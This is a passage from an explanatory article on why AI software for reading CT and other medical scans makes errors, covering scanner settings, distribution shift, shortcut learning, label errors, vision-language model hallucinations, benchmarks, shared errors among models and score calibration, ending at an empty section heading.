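Even the right series can look different from the images a model trained on. CT images contain noise, a random speckle that arises because the detectors count a limited number of X-ray photons. With simple reconstruction methods, it follows a rule:

noise ∝ 1 / √(dose × slice thickness)

Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. Thinner slices are noisier too, although they blend less tissue into each voxel. A sharp kernel also adds noise and can make the rim of a small dense object look brighter than it is.

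*Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the kernel affects a commercial program's results. The study used lung screening scans of 300 people in Tianjin, with several versions of each scan that differed only in image processing. The program checked each version for a "risk-dominant" nodule, the one with the largest solid part, which determines the patient's follow-up. Two radiologists had found such a nodule in 111 people.

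With a medium-soft kernel and 1 mm slices, the program flagged 77.5% of those 111 scans. With a sharp kernel, it flagged 31.5%. It still detected 82.0% of the nodules with the sharp kernel, compared with 87.4% with the medium-soft one, a difference that could be due to chance. But it classified many solid nodules as calcified, and calcified nodules did not count because they are usually harmless. In 58 of the 76 scans that the program missed with the sharp kernel, it had detected a nodule but put it in the wrong category. The likely cause is the exaggerated edges, which can raise the measured density of a small nodule into the range of calcium.

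The radiologists had judged nodule type on medium-soft images, which gives that kernel some advantage, but probably not enough to explain the 46-percentage-point gap. Slice thickness made no significant difference, with a sensitivity of 74.8% at 2 mm. Mao and colleagues did not test thicker slices, so their result does not show that 5 mm slices would be safe.

Dose matters less than the kernel until it becomes very low. In *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues placed artificial nodules in a model of a human chest, scanned it at three doses, and ran the images through four commercial systems. Results were similar at the standard dose and at about a third of it. Three systems had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.95 across all settings, but at an ultra-low dose, less than 3% of the standard, their sensitivity fell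 by 0.09, 0.11 and 0.07. The specificity of one of these systems also fell by 0.23. The fourth system had a lower average sensitivity, 0.68, but its sensitivity rose by 0.10 at reduced doses.

An artificial chest has no scars or mucus and does not breathe, so these sensitivities are probably higher than they would be in patients. The comparison between doses is more reliable because the nodules stayed the same.

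In *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025) scanned an artificial head with three aneurysms, two of 4 mm and one of 2 mm. They scanned it three times at each of 21 doses and reconstructed the images by two methods, then ran Aidoc's aneurysm software on the 126 resulting sets of images. With the hospital's usual reconstruction, the software marked both larger aneurysms every time at 8 milligray (mGy, the unit of dose) or more. At most lower doses, it marked one of the two in some repeats but not others, although the repeats differed only in random noise. With an older reconstruction method, it was also inconsistent at 15 and 19 mGy, where a radiologist would expect better images.

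The software marked the smallest aneurysm in only 3 of the 126 sets. Its FDA clearance covers aneurysms above 5 mm, so these misses fall outside it. More seriously, at the two lowest doses the software reported nine sets as free of aneurysms. Its built-in check for unusable scans, which covers motion, metal and weak contrast, had accepted all nine. Five neuroradiologists rated all three aneurysms as visible in every set above 2 mGy, but they knew there were three to look for, so their task was easier than the software's.

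Khan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, reviewed 100 studies and put the usual loss of accuracy on unfamiliar scanners, kernels or doses at 10 to 20%. Harmonization, which adjusts images from different scanners to resemble each other, kept the loss below 8% in several studies. Methods that only increase contrast can make nodules easier to detect, but they often distort the Hounsfield units used to distinguish calcium from soft tissue.

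### Changes in patients, equipment and prevalence

A distribution shift is a difference between the scans a model was built on and those it now receives. Its effect on the model's accuracy figures depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | Sensitivity and specificity | PPV and NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of patients | More old bleeds, more patients with past brain surgery | Can change | Can change |
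| Equipment or protocol | New scanner, sharper kernel | Can change | Can change |
| Prevalence alone | The same kinds of bleeds and healthy heads, but fewer bleeds | Stay the same | PPV falls, NPV rises |

These changes often happen together, but a hospital can partly separate them. If PPV has dropped, staff can put the new prevalence into the PPV formula and check whether the result matches the drop. If it doesn't, as with the Melbourne outpatients, the patients or the equipment probably differ too. Staff can isolate the effect of a kernel by reconstructing the same scans with two different kernels, as Mao and colleagues did.

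A model's sensitivity can fall sharply when scans differ from its training data. *Automatic rib fracture detection on postmortem CT data using deep learning* (Lopez-Melia, Magnin and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection model trained on 420 CTs of living patients. Its sensitivity, averaged over settings that allowed from 0.5 to 8 false alarms per scan, was 77.0% on 60 other scans of living patients and 19.8% on 19 scans of dead bodies.

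Most of the model's false alarms on the bodies were on fingers. Living patients raise their arms above their heads for a chest CT, which keeps their hands away from their ribs. Bodies in a morgue usually lie with their hands on the chest or belly, and the joint between two finger bones looks like a break in a thin bone. The model also marked heart-monitor cables, breathing tubes and zippers. At a fixed threshold, false alarms rose from 3.15 to 6.21 per scan.

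In this example, the position of the arms, the objects on the body, the dose and the kernel all changed at once. The bodies also had more fractures per scan (12.7, compared with 7.3), but that alone would not lower sensitivity. Part of the drop in sensitivity may be an artifact of scoring. The annotators of the clinical scans had drawn generous margins around each fracture, so the model drew large boxes, and some of these may have overlapped too little with the tightly drawn annotations of the postmortem fractures to count as correct.

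Lopez-Melia and colleagues also trained a version on 30 postmortem scans. It scored 70.2% on the bodies and 61.5% on living patients. For analysing postmortem scans, these 30 were far more useful as training data than the 420 scans of living patients. The smaller set may also have transferred better because it included hands and cables that the model had to learn to ignore.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

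A model can also do well in testing without having learned to recognize the disease. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that appears with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) showed this with CT scans for pancreatic cancer in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*. They trained the same kind of model separately on four versions of the scans and tested each model on held-out scans of the same version. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random cancer scan a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

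| Images for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Full image | 0.95 |
| Full image with the pancreas erased | 0.97 |
| Noise without anatomy | 0.98 |

The model did best when the pancreas was not visible. With the pancreas erased, the model could have been detecting real signs of cancer elsewhere, because pancreatic cancer can also widen the bile duct or spread to the liver. The noise images rule out that explanation. Mahmood and colleagues made them by subtracting neighboring slices from each other, which cancels most of the anatomy, and averaging small uniform patches of what remained.

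The cancer scans came from one public collection and the normal scans from another. One collection used General Electric scanners, the other used Philips and Siemens scanners, and the timing of the contrast agent also differed. The model could therefore separate the groups by how each scanner's images look. Mahmood and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered because too many details were missing from the files. Each test set had only 17 scans, so the exact AUCs are uncertain. However, every version of the model did significantly worse on a separate group of 116 patients.

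Few developers today would collect all their cancer scans from one source and all their normal scans from another, but milder versions of this problem can arise within a single hospital. If the sickest patients all go through the emergency department's scanner, a model could learn to associate that scanner's noise with bleeding. Mahmood and colleagues cite a similar case in chest X-rays, where a pneumonia model had learned to recognize metal tokens and then failed on images from new hospitals.

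Developers can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several methods on chest X-rays and retinal images. The best results came from balancing the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicted the disease, and also training the model to separate information about the disease from information about the shortcut. The methods require training images labeled for the shortcut, such as the patient's sex, so they are of little use against a shortcut that nobody has suspected.

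### Wrong labels and hidden subgroups

A model also learns the mistakes in its training labels. Labels taken from radiology reports can be incomplete even when the radiologist missed nothing, because radiologists write reports to answer a clinical question and may leave out findings that don't affect the answer. Programs that extract labels from the reports can add errors, for example by recording a bleed when the report rules one out.

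In the postmortem study, labels based on forensic reports missed 11% of the rib fractures eventually found. A radiologist first marked 619 fractures by following the reports, and a later review, with help from an early version of the model, added 79 more. The model had proposed 34 of the 79, all of which would have counted as false alarms under the original labels. The other 45 appeared neither in the reports nor among the model's findings. Only one radiologist did the annotation, so a few fractures may still be unlabelled.

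Information about the scans can be wrong too. The published description of the pancreatic cancer collection gave a slice thickness of 2.5 mm for every scan, but Mahmood and colleagues found values from 0.7 to 7.5 mm in the files.

If the labels do not distinguish between kinds of disease, an average can hide a group of cases that the model handles badly. The model trained on postmortem scans had an overall sensitivity of 70.2%, but it found only about half of the old fractures. Old fractures made up 15% of the fractures in the test set, so a model could miss all of them and still reach a sensitivity of 85%. They made up 35% of the fractures in the training set, so a shortage of examples may not fully explain the misses. Lopez-Melia and colleagues could measure this weakness only because their radiologist had labeled each fracture as old or recent.

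A product's design can also exclude some lesions. In the Tianjin screening study, the software left a lesion of almost 40,000 mm³ unmarked because it excludes anything above 30,000 mm³, which it treats as a mass rather than a nodule. Lesions of that size are rare in screening, but they may be cancers.

### Tests before installation

A hospital can find many of these problems before it relies on the software. It can detect input failures by sending a few weeks of scans through its real network and comparing the number of eligible scans with the number of results, as Chatterjee and colleagues did. Testing on hand-picked files would miss these failures because someone has already chosen the right series.

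To test scanner settings, staff can reconstruct the same scans with every kernel the hospital uses. They can also scan an artificial head or chest at different doses, which would be unethical with patients, and repeat the test after each scanner update. Goelz and colleagues recommend this kind of check. But a test on one artificial head with three aneurysms doesn't measure false alarms in patients with tumors or past surgery.

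For distribution shift, the hospital needs a test on its own patients. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, cite research in which performance fell by up to 24% on outside data. The test must also be large enough. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly this many scans with the disease:

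n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 138 scans that show the finding. At a prevalence of 10%, it would have to collect about 1,400 scans to get them. Subgroups are harder to test because they contain fewer cases. If a hospital has 20 old bleeds and the software finds 18, the true sensitivity for old bleeds could be from about 70% to 97%. Few hospitals can test every subgroup this way, so they also depend on what developers publish. Stogiannos and colleagues cite a review in which more than 75% of AI studies reported no failure analysis.

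Shortcuts are difficult for a hospital to detect, because the noise test requires training a new model, which only the developer can do. But the hospital can compare false alarms across its scanners for similar patients. If healthy heads trigger more alerts on the emergency scanner than on the others, image quality or a shortcut could be the cause. To find label errors, experts need to reread a sample of scans without seeing the original reports. The sample should include scans on which the report and the software agree, since both may have missed the same thing.

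### Errors without a known cause

In the Wisconsin study of Aidoc's bleed software, sensitivity and PPV were lower than in earlier publications, and the researchers could not identify the cause. Ridley reports that the software raised 74 false alarms and missed 27 bleeds, and that 77% of the false alarms came from harmless dense structures. The researchers used radiomics, which turns brightness and texture into numbers, to compare the images that the software got right with those it got wrong, but found no systematic difference.

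Prevalence may explain part of the lower PPV. Specificity was in line with earlier results, so a large drop in PPV would suggest that a smaller share of the Wisconsin patients had a bleed. Prevalence would not explain the lower sensitivity. The radiomics comparison checked correct Wisconsin cases only against incorrect ones, so it could not have detected a difference from Aidoc's training data that all the Wisconsin scans shared. The researchers would have needed the training scans to find one.

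*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) reports a test of whether Aidoc's software could find unsuspected clots in the lungs on 5,042 CTs ordered for other reasons. The software rejected 34 scans, and its performance differed between scanners. The study could not explain either result. According to the paper, doing so would require proprietary information from Aidoc and from the scanner makers, Siemens and Philips. Outside researchers rarely have access to such information.

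## Errors of models that read scans and write text

A bleed detector can be wrong about whether a head CT shows a bleed and, in some products, about where it is. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request, called a prompt, and typically answers in free text, either a single diagnosis or a whole report. One model can cover hundreds of conditions, but it can also make errors a detector can't, such as describing an operation the patient never had.

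### How a model describes something that isn't there

Most of these models have two parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A language model takes those numbers together with the prompt and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole text is a product:

P(text) = P(token 1 | image, prompt) × P(token 2 | token 1, image, prompt) × …

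None of the probabilities in this product measures whether a sentence matches the image. If the training reports often mention cysts after the word "kidneys", the wording alone can make a mention of cysts probable, even when the encoder has detected none. Such an invented finding is often called a hallucination.

Other errors arise in the same way. "Left" and "right" fit equally well into most sentences, so if the image gives only a weak signal about the side, the model chooses almost at random. A conclusion can contradict the description above it because nothing forces the two to agree. If the prompt includes the patient's history, that history makes some diagnoses likely before the model takes the image into account.

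Some vision-language models score how well an image matches each of several prewritten statements, such as "a pulmonary nodule in the right upper lobe", instead of writing their own text. They can't report findings that none of the statements describe, but they can still give the wrong statement the highest score.

### A few slices or the whole scan

General-purpose chat models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were trained on text and pictures of every kind, and people usually give them one or a few images. An abdominal CT can have more than 300 slices, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, so someone who uploads three slices gives the model about 1% of the scan.

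When someone uploads only selected slices of a CT scan, the model can't use the neighboring slices to tell a nodule from a blood vessel seen end-on. The person uploading has also done part of the work by choosing the slices that look suspicious, and the model can't find disease that appears only in the other slices. An ordinary picture file also stores shades of gray instead of Hounsfield units, so the model can't measure whether a bright spot has the density of calcium or of blood.

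Other models learn from complete CT volumes. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) describes Merlin, a model trained on three-dimensional abdominal scans linked to radiology reports and diagnosis codes. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026) presents CT-CHAT, a chat model for CT volumes tuned on 2.7 million question–answer pairs. *Astra* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports. Doctors using it drafted chest CT reports 29.6% faster and wrote abdominal reports that were 11.3% more complete, but neither figure measures errors in the drafts.

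Chat models can still fail to find abnormalities when given access to the whole scan. *ABRA* (2026) tested models that operated a scan viewer themselves and had to mark lung nodules. When the benchmark supplied the findings, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00, so both could use the software well enough. When they had to find the nodules themselves, they scored 0.03 and 0.02. The best score on that task was 0.25, from Gemini 3 Flash.

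### RadLE and its classification of errors

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave chat models 50 difficult cases, 24 of them CT and the rest X-ray or MRI. For each case, the model saw a single image with no clinical history and had to name one diagnosis. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. On the CT cases alone, GPT-5 scored 22%, Gemini 29% and the radiologists 79%. The human figures for CT are doubtful, because the trainees' reported scores for each image type range from 53% to 58%, which can't average to 45% overall.

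Those scores describe models that their makers have since replaced. The classification of errors is still useful. Datta and colleagues drew it from the reasoning that the models wrote out before answering, and illustrated it with GPT-5's mistakes on the mixed set of images:

| Category | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Missed finding | Overlooked the ballooned lower end of a ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder |
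| Perceptual | Invented finding | Reported many cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
| Perceptual | Wrong place | Found a cyst in the chest but did not place it inside the heart |
| Interpretive | Wrong explanation | Noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint |
| Interpretive | Stopping too early | Settled on one brainstem disease without considering the inherited malformation that was there |
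| Communication | Conclusion contradicts findings | Described overinflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

The first two examples are from one patient, and the invented cysts led GPT-5 to diagnose an inherited kidney disease. A doctor who looked at the image could quickly dismiss the cysts but would still have to find the abnormal ureter unaided. The last error in the table is the easiest to catch because a reader can spot the contradiction without the image, as long as the model shows both its description and its conclusion.

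Datta and colleagues also describe biases that can contribute to any of these errors. GPT-5 tended to diagnose unusual chest diseases as common acute ones, such as pneumonia, perhaps because its training data contained many more examples of the common ones. Some mistakes came partly from the test. For example, one foot had two abnormal connections between bones, and the model identified both in its reasoning but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis. The written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, so the categories describe what went wrong better than they explain why.

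Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its accuracy, which went from 25% to 26%, but increased its average response time from about 10 seconds to 66.

### ClinEdge and newer chat models

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested newer systems on 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopedics. The evidence is mainly from X-rays, since 25 cases used X-rays alone and only two included CT. An orthopedic surgeon graded every response against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

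The seven systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21.0%. Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B passed 8 cases each (25.0%), Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and Perplexity passed 7 each, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek Vision passed 5 each (15.6%). With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear from these scores whether chat models have improved since RadLE, because a RadLE answer only had to name the disease, whereas many ClinEdge answers also had to propose acceptable treatment. Sharma and colleagues also chose cases they expected the models to get wrong, and no doctors took the test for comparison. They keep 28 of the 32 cases secret and may sell evaluations on them. Keeping the cases secret stops developers from training models on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the cases.

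The paper sorts 18 kinds of failure into five families:

- **Reading the image.** Systems often stopped at the first abnormality. On one X-ray with two fractures, only two of the seven found both. In a case after surgery, systems invented a fracture and an operation to fix it, and missed the hardware that was really there.
- **Diagnosis and treatment.** Plans were often generic or too aggressive. For a woman with knee pain after a fall, two systems recommended replacing her artificial knee, which the graders considered unnecessary.
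- **Use of the history.** Systems followed a misleading history or raised the alarm over a harmless complaint.
- **Consistency.** ChatGPT gave different diagnoses for the same knee X-ray on different dates.
- **Question format.** Sharma and colleagues posed six cases both as multiple choice and as open questions. In 16 of 42 pairs, a system passed one version and failed the other.

In one case, Sharma and colleagues paired an image with a conflicting history to test which of the two the systems relied on. All seven systems chose the right option, but three failed because they had misread the image to fit the history or stopped analyzing it. A test that scored only the final choice would have given all seven full marks. The same weakness could matter in hospitals, where referral forms often name a suspected disease.

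### Why a vote cannot recover a shared miss

Taking the majority answer from several models is a good safeguard when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In ClinEdge, all seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of them chose the same wrong option. The test's design partly explains this, because several of the wrong options were answers the systems had already given to the open-ended version.

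Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, measured shared misses on CT with far more data. They gave five publicly available models 26,085 real lung CT slices from seven datasets. About half the slices showed a nodule. Each model had to decide whether a slice showed a nodule and, for those that did, name the lobe and estimate the nodule's size.

Lingshu was the best model at detecting nodules on unmarked slices, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 65.3%, where guessing gives 50%. MedGemma's score rose from 60.8% to 95.8% when the researchers drew a box around the nodule. But they drew boxes only on slices with a nodule, so a model could score well by answering "yes" whenever there was a box, and only the scores on unmarked slices measure detection.

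One model, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" to almost everything, so Tushar and Rubin left it out of the analysis of shared errors. The other four all missed the nodule in 50.5% of cases. If their errors had been independent, the share would have been the product of their miss rates q:

q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ = 38.4%

The product could be that high only if the models missed at least 79% of the nodules on average. Most of the 50.5% therefore comes from each model's weakness, and their tendency to miss the same nodules added 12 percentage points.

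Models can miss the same nodules even if they have nothing in common, because some nodules are harder to see. Suppose half the nodules are easy, and each of four models misses 20% of them. The other half are hard, and each model misses 90%. Within each half, the models' misses are independent. Each model then misses 55% of all nodules. If their misses were independent across all nodules, all four would miss the same 9%. Instead they all miss the same 33%, nearly all of them hard. Shared training data can also increase the overlap, but neither this study nor ClinEdge can separate the two causes.

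Voting cannot produce a correct answer that none of the models gave. If all four models answer "no", a majority vote, a weighted vote and a rule that flags the slice after a single "yes" all give "no". The single-"yes" rule would have found at most 49.5% of the nodules in this study, and it would have raised every false alarm from all four models. A majority vote would also have missed the nodules that only one model found. In practice, voting among the five models gave a balanced accuracy of 59.9%, worse than Lingshu alone. Ensembles that monitor a detector have the same limit, because their models can all agree on a wrong answer.

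The models also shared errors about location. All four named the wrong lobe for 23.3% of the nodules, compared with an expected 10.9%. Voting did help here when Tushar and Rubin weighted each model by its accuracy on synthetic CT, which is computer-generated, so the correct answers are known. The weighted vote beat the model that did best on synthetic scans, but not the one that did best on real scans.

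To detect errors, the study used the synthetic scans to estimate how trustworthy each vote was. Answering only for the half of the slices with the more trustworthy votes cut the error rate from 40% to 25%, which is still far too high to leave those answers unchecked. The study used one slice through the center of each nodule. This reflects how people use chat models, but it can't show how the models would do with a whole scan.

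### RADAR, a model built for abdominal CT

Results are much better for RADAR, a vision-language model that learned from hundreds of thousands of CT volumes. Qi Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a hospital in Hangzhou and other institutions published it in *Science* in September 2026. According to their summary, RADAR covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures and learned from existing reports without manual labels. It separates the scan into structures and links each one to the matching part of the report, so that a small finding in the pancreas is not lost among hundreds of slices. It scores each finding rather than writing a report.

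il Fatto Nisseno's *Salute* (2026) gives the main results. The mean AUC was 0.913 across the 146 findings, compared with 0.776 for the best competing vision-language model. It was 0.895 at eight outside centers and 0.904 on more than 27,000 emergency scans, a setting for which the developers had not specifically trained the model. A drop of 0.018 at outside centers is small.

An AUC of 0.913 means that a randomly chosen scan with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it about 91% of the time. The AUC does not measure how many errors a doctor would see, because that depends on the score threshold for flagging a finding.

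A model that checks for 146 findings needs a far higher specificity on each than a detector that checks for one. As a rough calculation, assume that the scores for scans with and without a finding follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.913, a threshold with 90% specificity would then give a sensitivity of about 74%. At that specificity for each of the 146 findings, the average healthy scan would have about 15 false positives. Raising specificity to 99% would cut this to about 1.5 but lower sensitivity to about 34%. Real scores needn't follow bell curves, and some findings will be much easier to detect than others.

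RADAR also outperformed most of the radiologists in a test on 300 patients, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. On average, it did better than 23 of the 26 radiologists, who came from 14 institutions, and the three who did slightly better than the model were all senior. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. According to Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans*, DAMO Academy intends the model for research only until it has been improved further and tested in prospective studies.

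RADAR was much weaker at telling one lesion from another than at detecting lesions. *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi et al., 2026) tested it on 517 patients from another hospital who had known liver tumors, taking the highest of its four liver tumor scores as its diagnosis. RADAR was right in 54.4% of cases, and it labeled 129 of the 421 malignant tumors (31%) as hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Trusting that label could delay cancer treatment.

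This happens because RADAR scores each finding separately. A hemangioma score of 0.7 and a cancer score of 0.6 are not on a common scale, so the disease with the higher score may not be the more likely one. Yamagishi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on RADAR's internal features, using images from four stages of the contrast injection. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the classifier mislabeled only five malignant tumors as hemangioma. RADAR's internal features contained much of the information needed to tell the tumors apart, but its scores did not reflect it. The study did not rule out that the classifier also used shortcuts.

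Training on CT volumes doesn't guarantee good results at another hospital either. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) tested Merlin on outside abdominal scans. Its AUC was 0.885 for an enlarged spleen but only 0.524 for a blocked bowel and 0.528 for free air, which can mean the bowel has burst. The last two results are barely better than guessing, and both conditions can be emergencies. In *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026), Merlin wrote reports on non-contrast scans from an outside center. Its score for agreement with the radiologists' reports rose from 5.0 as released to 26.6 after further training for the task.

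### Does a model's stated confidence predict its errors?

In ClinEdge, no system expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined to answer in any case that it failed. Doctors who accepted the confident answers and checked only the rest would therefore have missed these errors. RadLE doesn't show whether chat models express doubt when they are wrong, because its prompt forbade any mention of uncertainty.

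The most detailed evidence is from brain MRI, not CT. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) asked eight openly available models whether single MRI slices showed a tumor or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. It then tested every possible confidence threshold for each model on slices from patients treated for brain tumors. No threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the slices, and no other model's for more than 2.5%.

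Confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether the answer was right. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there. For "no" answers, it averaged about 91%, whether they were right or wrong. MedGemma-4B's confidence averaged 95%, even though it missed more than half of the abnormal slices. The models were barely less confident when lesions were small, although they missed small lesions far more often.

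Sabbaghziarani and colleagues show mathematically why such a signal can mislead. When confidence depends only on the answer, its covariance with correctness is:

q(1 − q) × (confidence in "yes" − confidence in "no") × (PPV − NPV)

Gemma-4-12B is more confident when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no". Its confidence therefore goes with correctness only where its "yes" answers are right more often than its "no" answers (PPV higher than NPV). That was true of the tumor patients, since 70% of their slices were abnormal. In healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong, and confidence correlated negatively with correctness (−0.82).

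The MRI figures may not hold for CT, but the formula applies to any scan. In most hospital departments, a far smaller share of scans is abnormal than in this study. Gemma-4-12B gives its "yes" answers with the most confidence, but if only 10% of the slices had been abnormal, 81% of those answers would have been wrong.

The study has weaknesses that could exaggerate the errors. The correct answers came from outlines of the tumors, not from an expert's reading of each slice, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable. But when the researchers retested four models on large lesions and on normal slices far from any lesion, all four still missed the 5% target. Other signals may work better than the confidence a model puts into words. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite research in which probabilities taken from inside the model often separated right from wrong answers more safely.

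## Telling from a single scan that the AI may be wrong

Sensitivity and PPV describe a program's results over many scans, but a radiologist reading one scan needs to know whether the output for that scan is likely to be wrong. A chat model's stated confidence is a poor guide. Researchers have developed other signals, which differ in the information they require.

| Method | What it takes in | What it computes | Can a hospital use it on a closed product? |
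|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | The model's score and past scans with known answers | Probability of disease | Only if the product shows its score |
| Altered copies | Slightly changed versions of the scan | How much the output changes | Yes, if the product accepts the copies |
| Random dropout | One scan, run many times with parts of the network switched off | Spread of the scores | No |
| Ensemble | The outputs of several models | Disagreement between them | Yes, with separate models |
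| Detector of unfamiliar scans | The image, or numbers from inside the network | Distance from familiar scans | Only a version that uses the image alone |
| Anatomical check | The marked location and a map of the anatomy | Whether the finding is in a possible place | Yes, if the product marks locations |

The last column matters because hospitals usually buy closed products. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, point out that nearly all methods for judging outputs in real time need the training data, the model's weights or its intermediate results. Commercial vendors typically share none of these.

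### The score and its calibration

A detector's score runs from 0 to 1 and looks like a probability, but nothing in ordinary training guarantees that it behaves like one. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated program gives 100 scans a score of 0.8, about 80 of them will show the disease. To measure calibration, researchers group scans by score and compare each group's average score with the share that has the disease. Here is an invented example with 1,000 head CTs:

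| Score range | Scans | Average score | Scans with a bleed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 28 (4%) | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.50 | 60 (30%) | 0.20 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 0.90 | 70 (70%) | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of scans:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.067

A radiologist who read a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability would expect 10 false alarms in 100 and get 30. The overall result looks small because most scans are in the lowest group.

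A well-calibrated score can still be useless. In this example, 158 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed. A program that gave every scan a score of 0.158 would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores would not distinguish scans with a bleed from scans without one.

The usual repair is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw output z by a number T before turning it into a probability:

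p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With z = 3, the probability is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of scans with known answers. Changing T does not change the order of the scans, so if a scan with a missed bleed scored below most healthy scans, it still will. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reports this limit in retinal photographs, where temperature scaling did not improve the choice of which pixels to pass to a human.

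In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to improve calibration on CT. They trained the abdominal CT model Merlin to detect lung clots and brain bleeds, then treated the resulting models as closed products that output only a probability. Their own method runs the model on 18 altered copies of each scan and combines the outputs using learned weights.

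| Method | Calibration error, lung clots | Calibration error, brain bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| Random dropout, 100 runs | 0.240 | 0.050 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.224 | 0.031 |
| Altered copies with learned weights | 0.109 | 0.029 |

The altered copies gave the best calibration on both tasks without any access to the model, but they did not improve detection. The clot model's AUC was only about 0.65 before and no higher afterward. The method also needs scans with known answers (about 1,800 for clots and 2,200 for bleeds in this study), and Le and colleagues have not tried it on a commercial product.

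Even a well-calibrated score goes wrong when prevalence changes. The bleed dataset had a prevalence of 41%. Suppose a score of 0.80 is accurate there, which means odds of 4 to 1. In a department with 10% prevalence and otherwise similar patients, the odds shrink in proportion to the odds of disease in each setting:

4 × (0.10/0.90) / (0.41/0.59) = 0.64

These odds correspond to a probability of 39%, so the same score would be wrong more often than right.

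New equipment can make an AI's confidence even less reliable. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of blood-cell images, the calibration error rose from 0.004 to 0.348 on images from other sources. Between 16 and 32 labeled images from the new source were enough to correct most of the error. A hospital would probably need many more CT scans, because if 10% of head CTs show a bleed, 32 scans would include only about three.

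Many products show no score, and the rest use different scales. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, give the example of two mammography programs, one that scores from 1 to 10 and one that uses percentages. A software update can also change what a given score means. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that hospitals run the software on their own past cases and show radiologists two error rates next to each score: how often scans at or above that score turned out healthy, and how often scans below it turned out diseased. This seems sensible, but they present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

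A confidence score may add little, as the Siemens prototype from Würzburg shows. It reports a confidence between 50% and 100%, which combines a calibrated score with a measure of the model's internal uncertainty. The marketed version of the software shows no confidence score. Tombach and colleagues tried treating every scan below 60% as suspicious, which added 73 reviews among 2,960 scans and reduced the number of missed bleeds by three. The 16 bleeds still missed all had a confidence of at least 60%. The team chose the cutoff on the same scans, so it may do worse on new ones. How to set such a cutoff is a separate decision, and one option is to use conformal methods, which aim to cap the error rate.

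### Repeated runs on one scan

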